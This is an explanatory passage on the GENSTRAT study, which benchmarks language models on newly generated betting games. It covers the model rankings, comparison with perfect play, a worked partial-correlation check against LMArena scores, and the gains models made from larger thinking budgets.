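Another problem with well-known games is that models may have read about them. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by generating 50 new two-player betting games and running more than 40,000 matches between 12 models.

GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above average, and Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 below. The researchers report that newer and larger models generally did better, but the comparison is across families and the leading models' sizes are undisclosed. Among models with public sizes, the larger ones didn't always do better. Gemma 4 31B finished 2.6 chips per game ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than twice as many parameters.

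Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate perfect play for 27 of the games, which is a better standard than human behaviour. Five leading models broke even against perfect play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. The models differed most in games where the best move depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds.

Models also ranked similarly in six other games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two rankings across ten models. To check whether general capability alone explained this similarity, the researchers held constant each model's score on LMArena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer. The correlation was still 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 1.00.

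This suggests a strategic ability that general capability does not explain, but LMArena may be too rough a measure to settle the matter. The correlation between x and y with z held constant is:

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

Even if general capability fully explained why the two game rankings agree, they could still correlate strongly after controlling for LMArena, because LMArena measures capability imperfectly. If LMArena correlated only 0.7 with each ranking and the rankings correlated 0.95 with each other, the partial correlation would be (0.95 − 0.49) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90, the same as the published figure. Estimating capability from several benchmarks, as observational scaling laws do, would make for a stricter test.

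The study's cleanest comparison varied the compute spent while answering. The researchers ran GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro with small and large thinking budgets, on identical deals and against the same opponents. All four models won more chips with the larger budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, 0.53 chips per game, and was the only one whose gain was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the least, 0.06. If the budget made no difference, all four models would improve by chance one time in 16. Each model was compared with itself, so neither size nor training compute can explain the gains.
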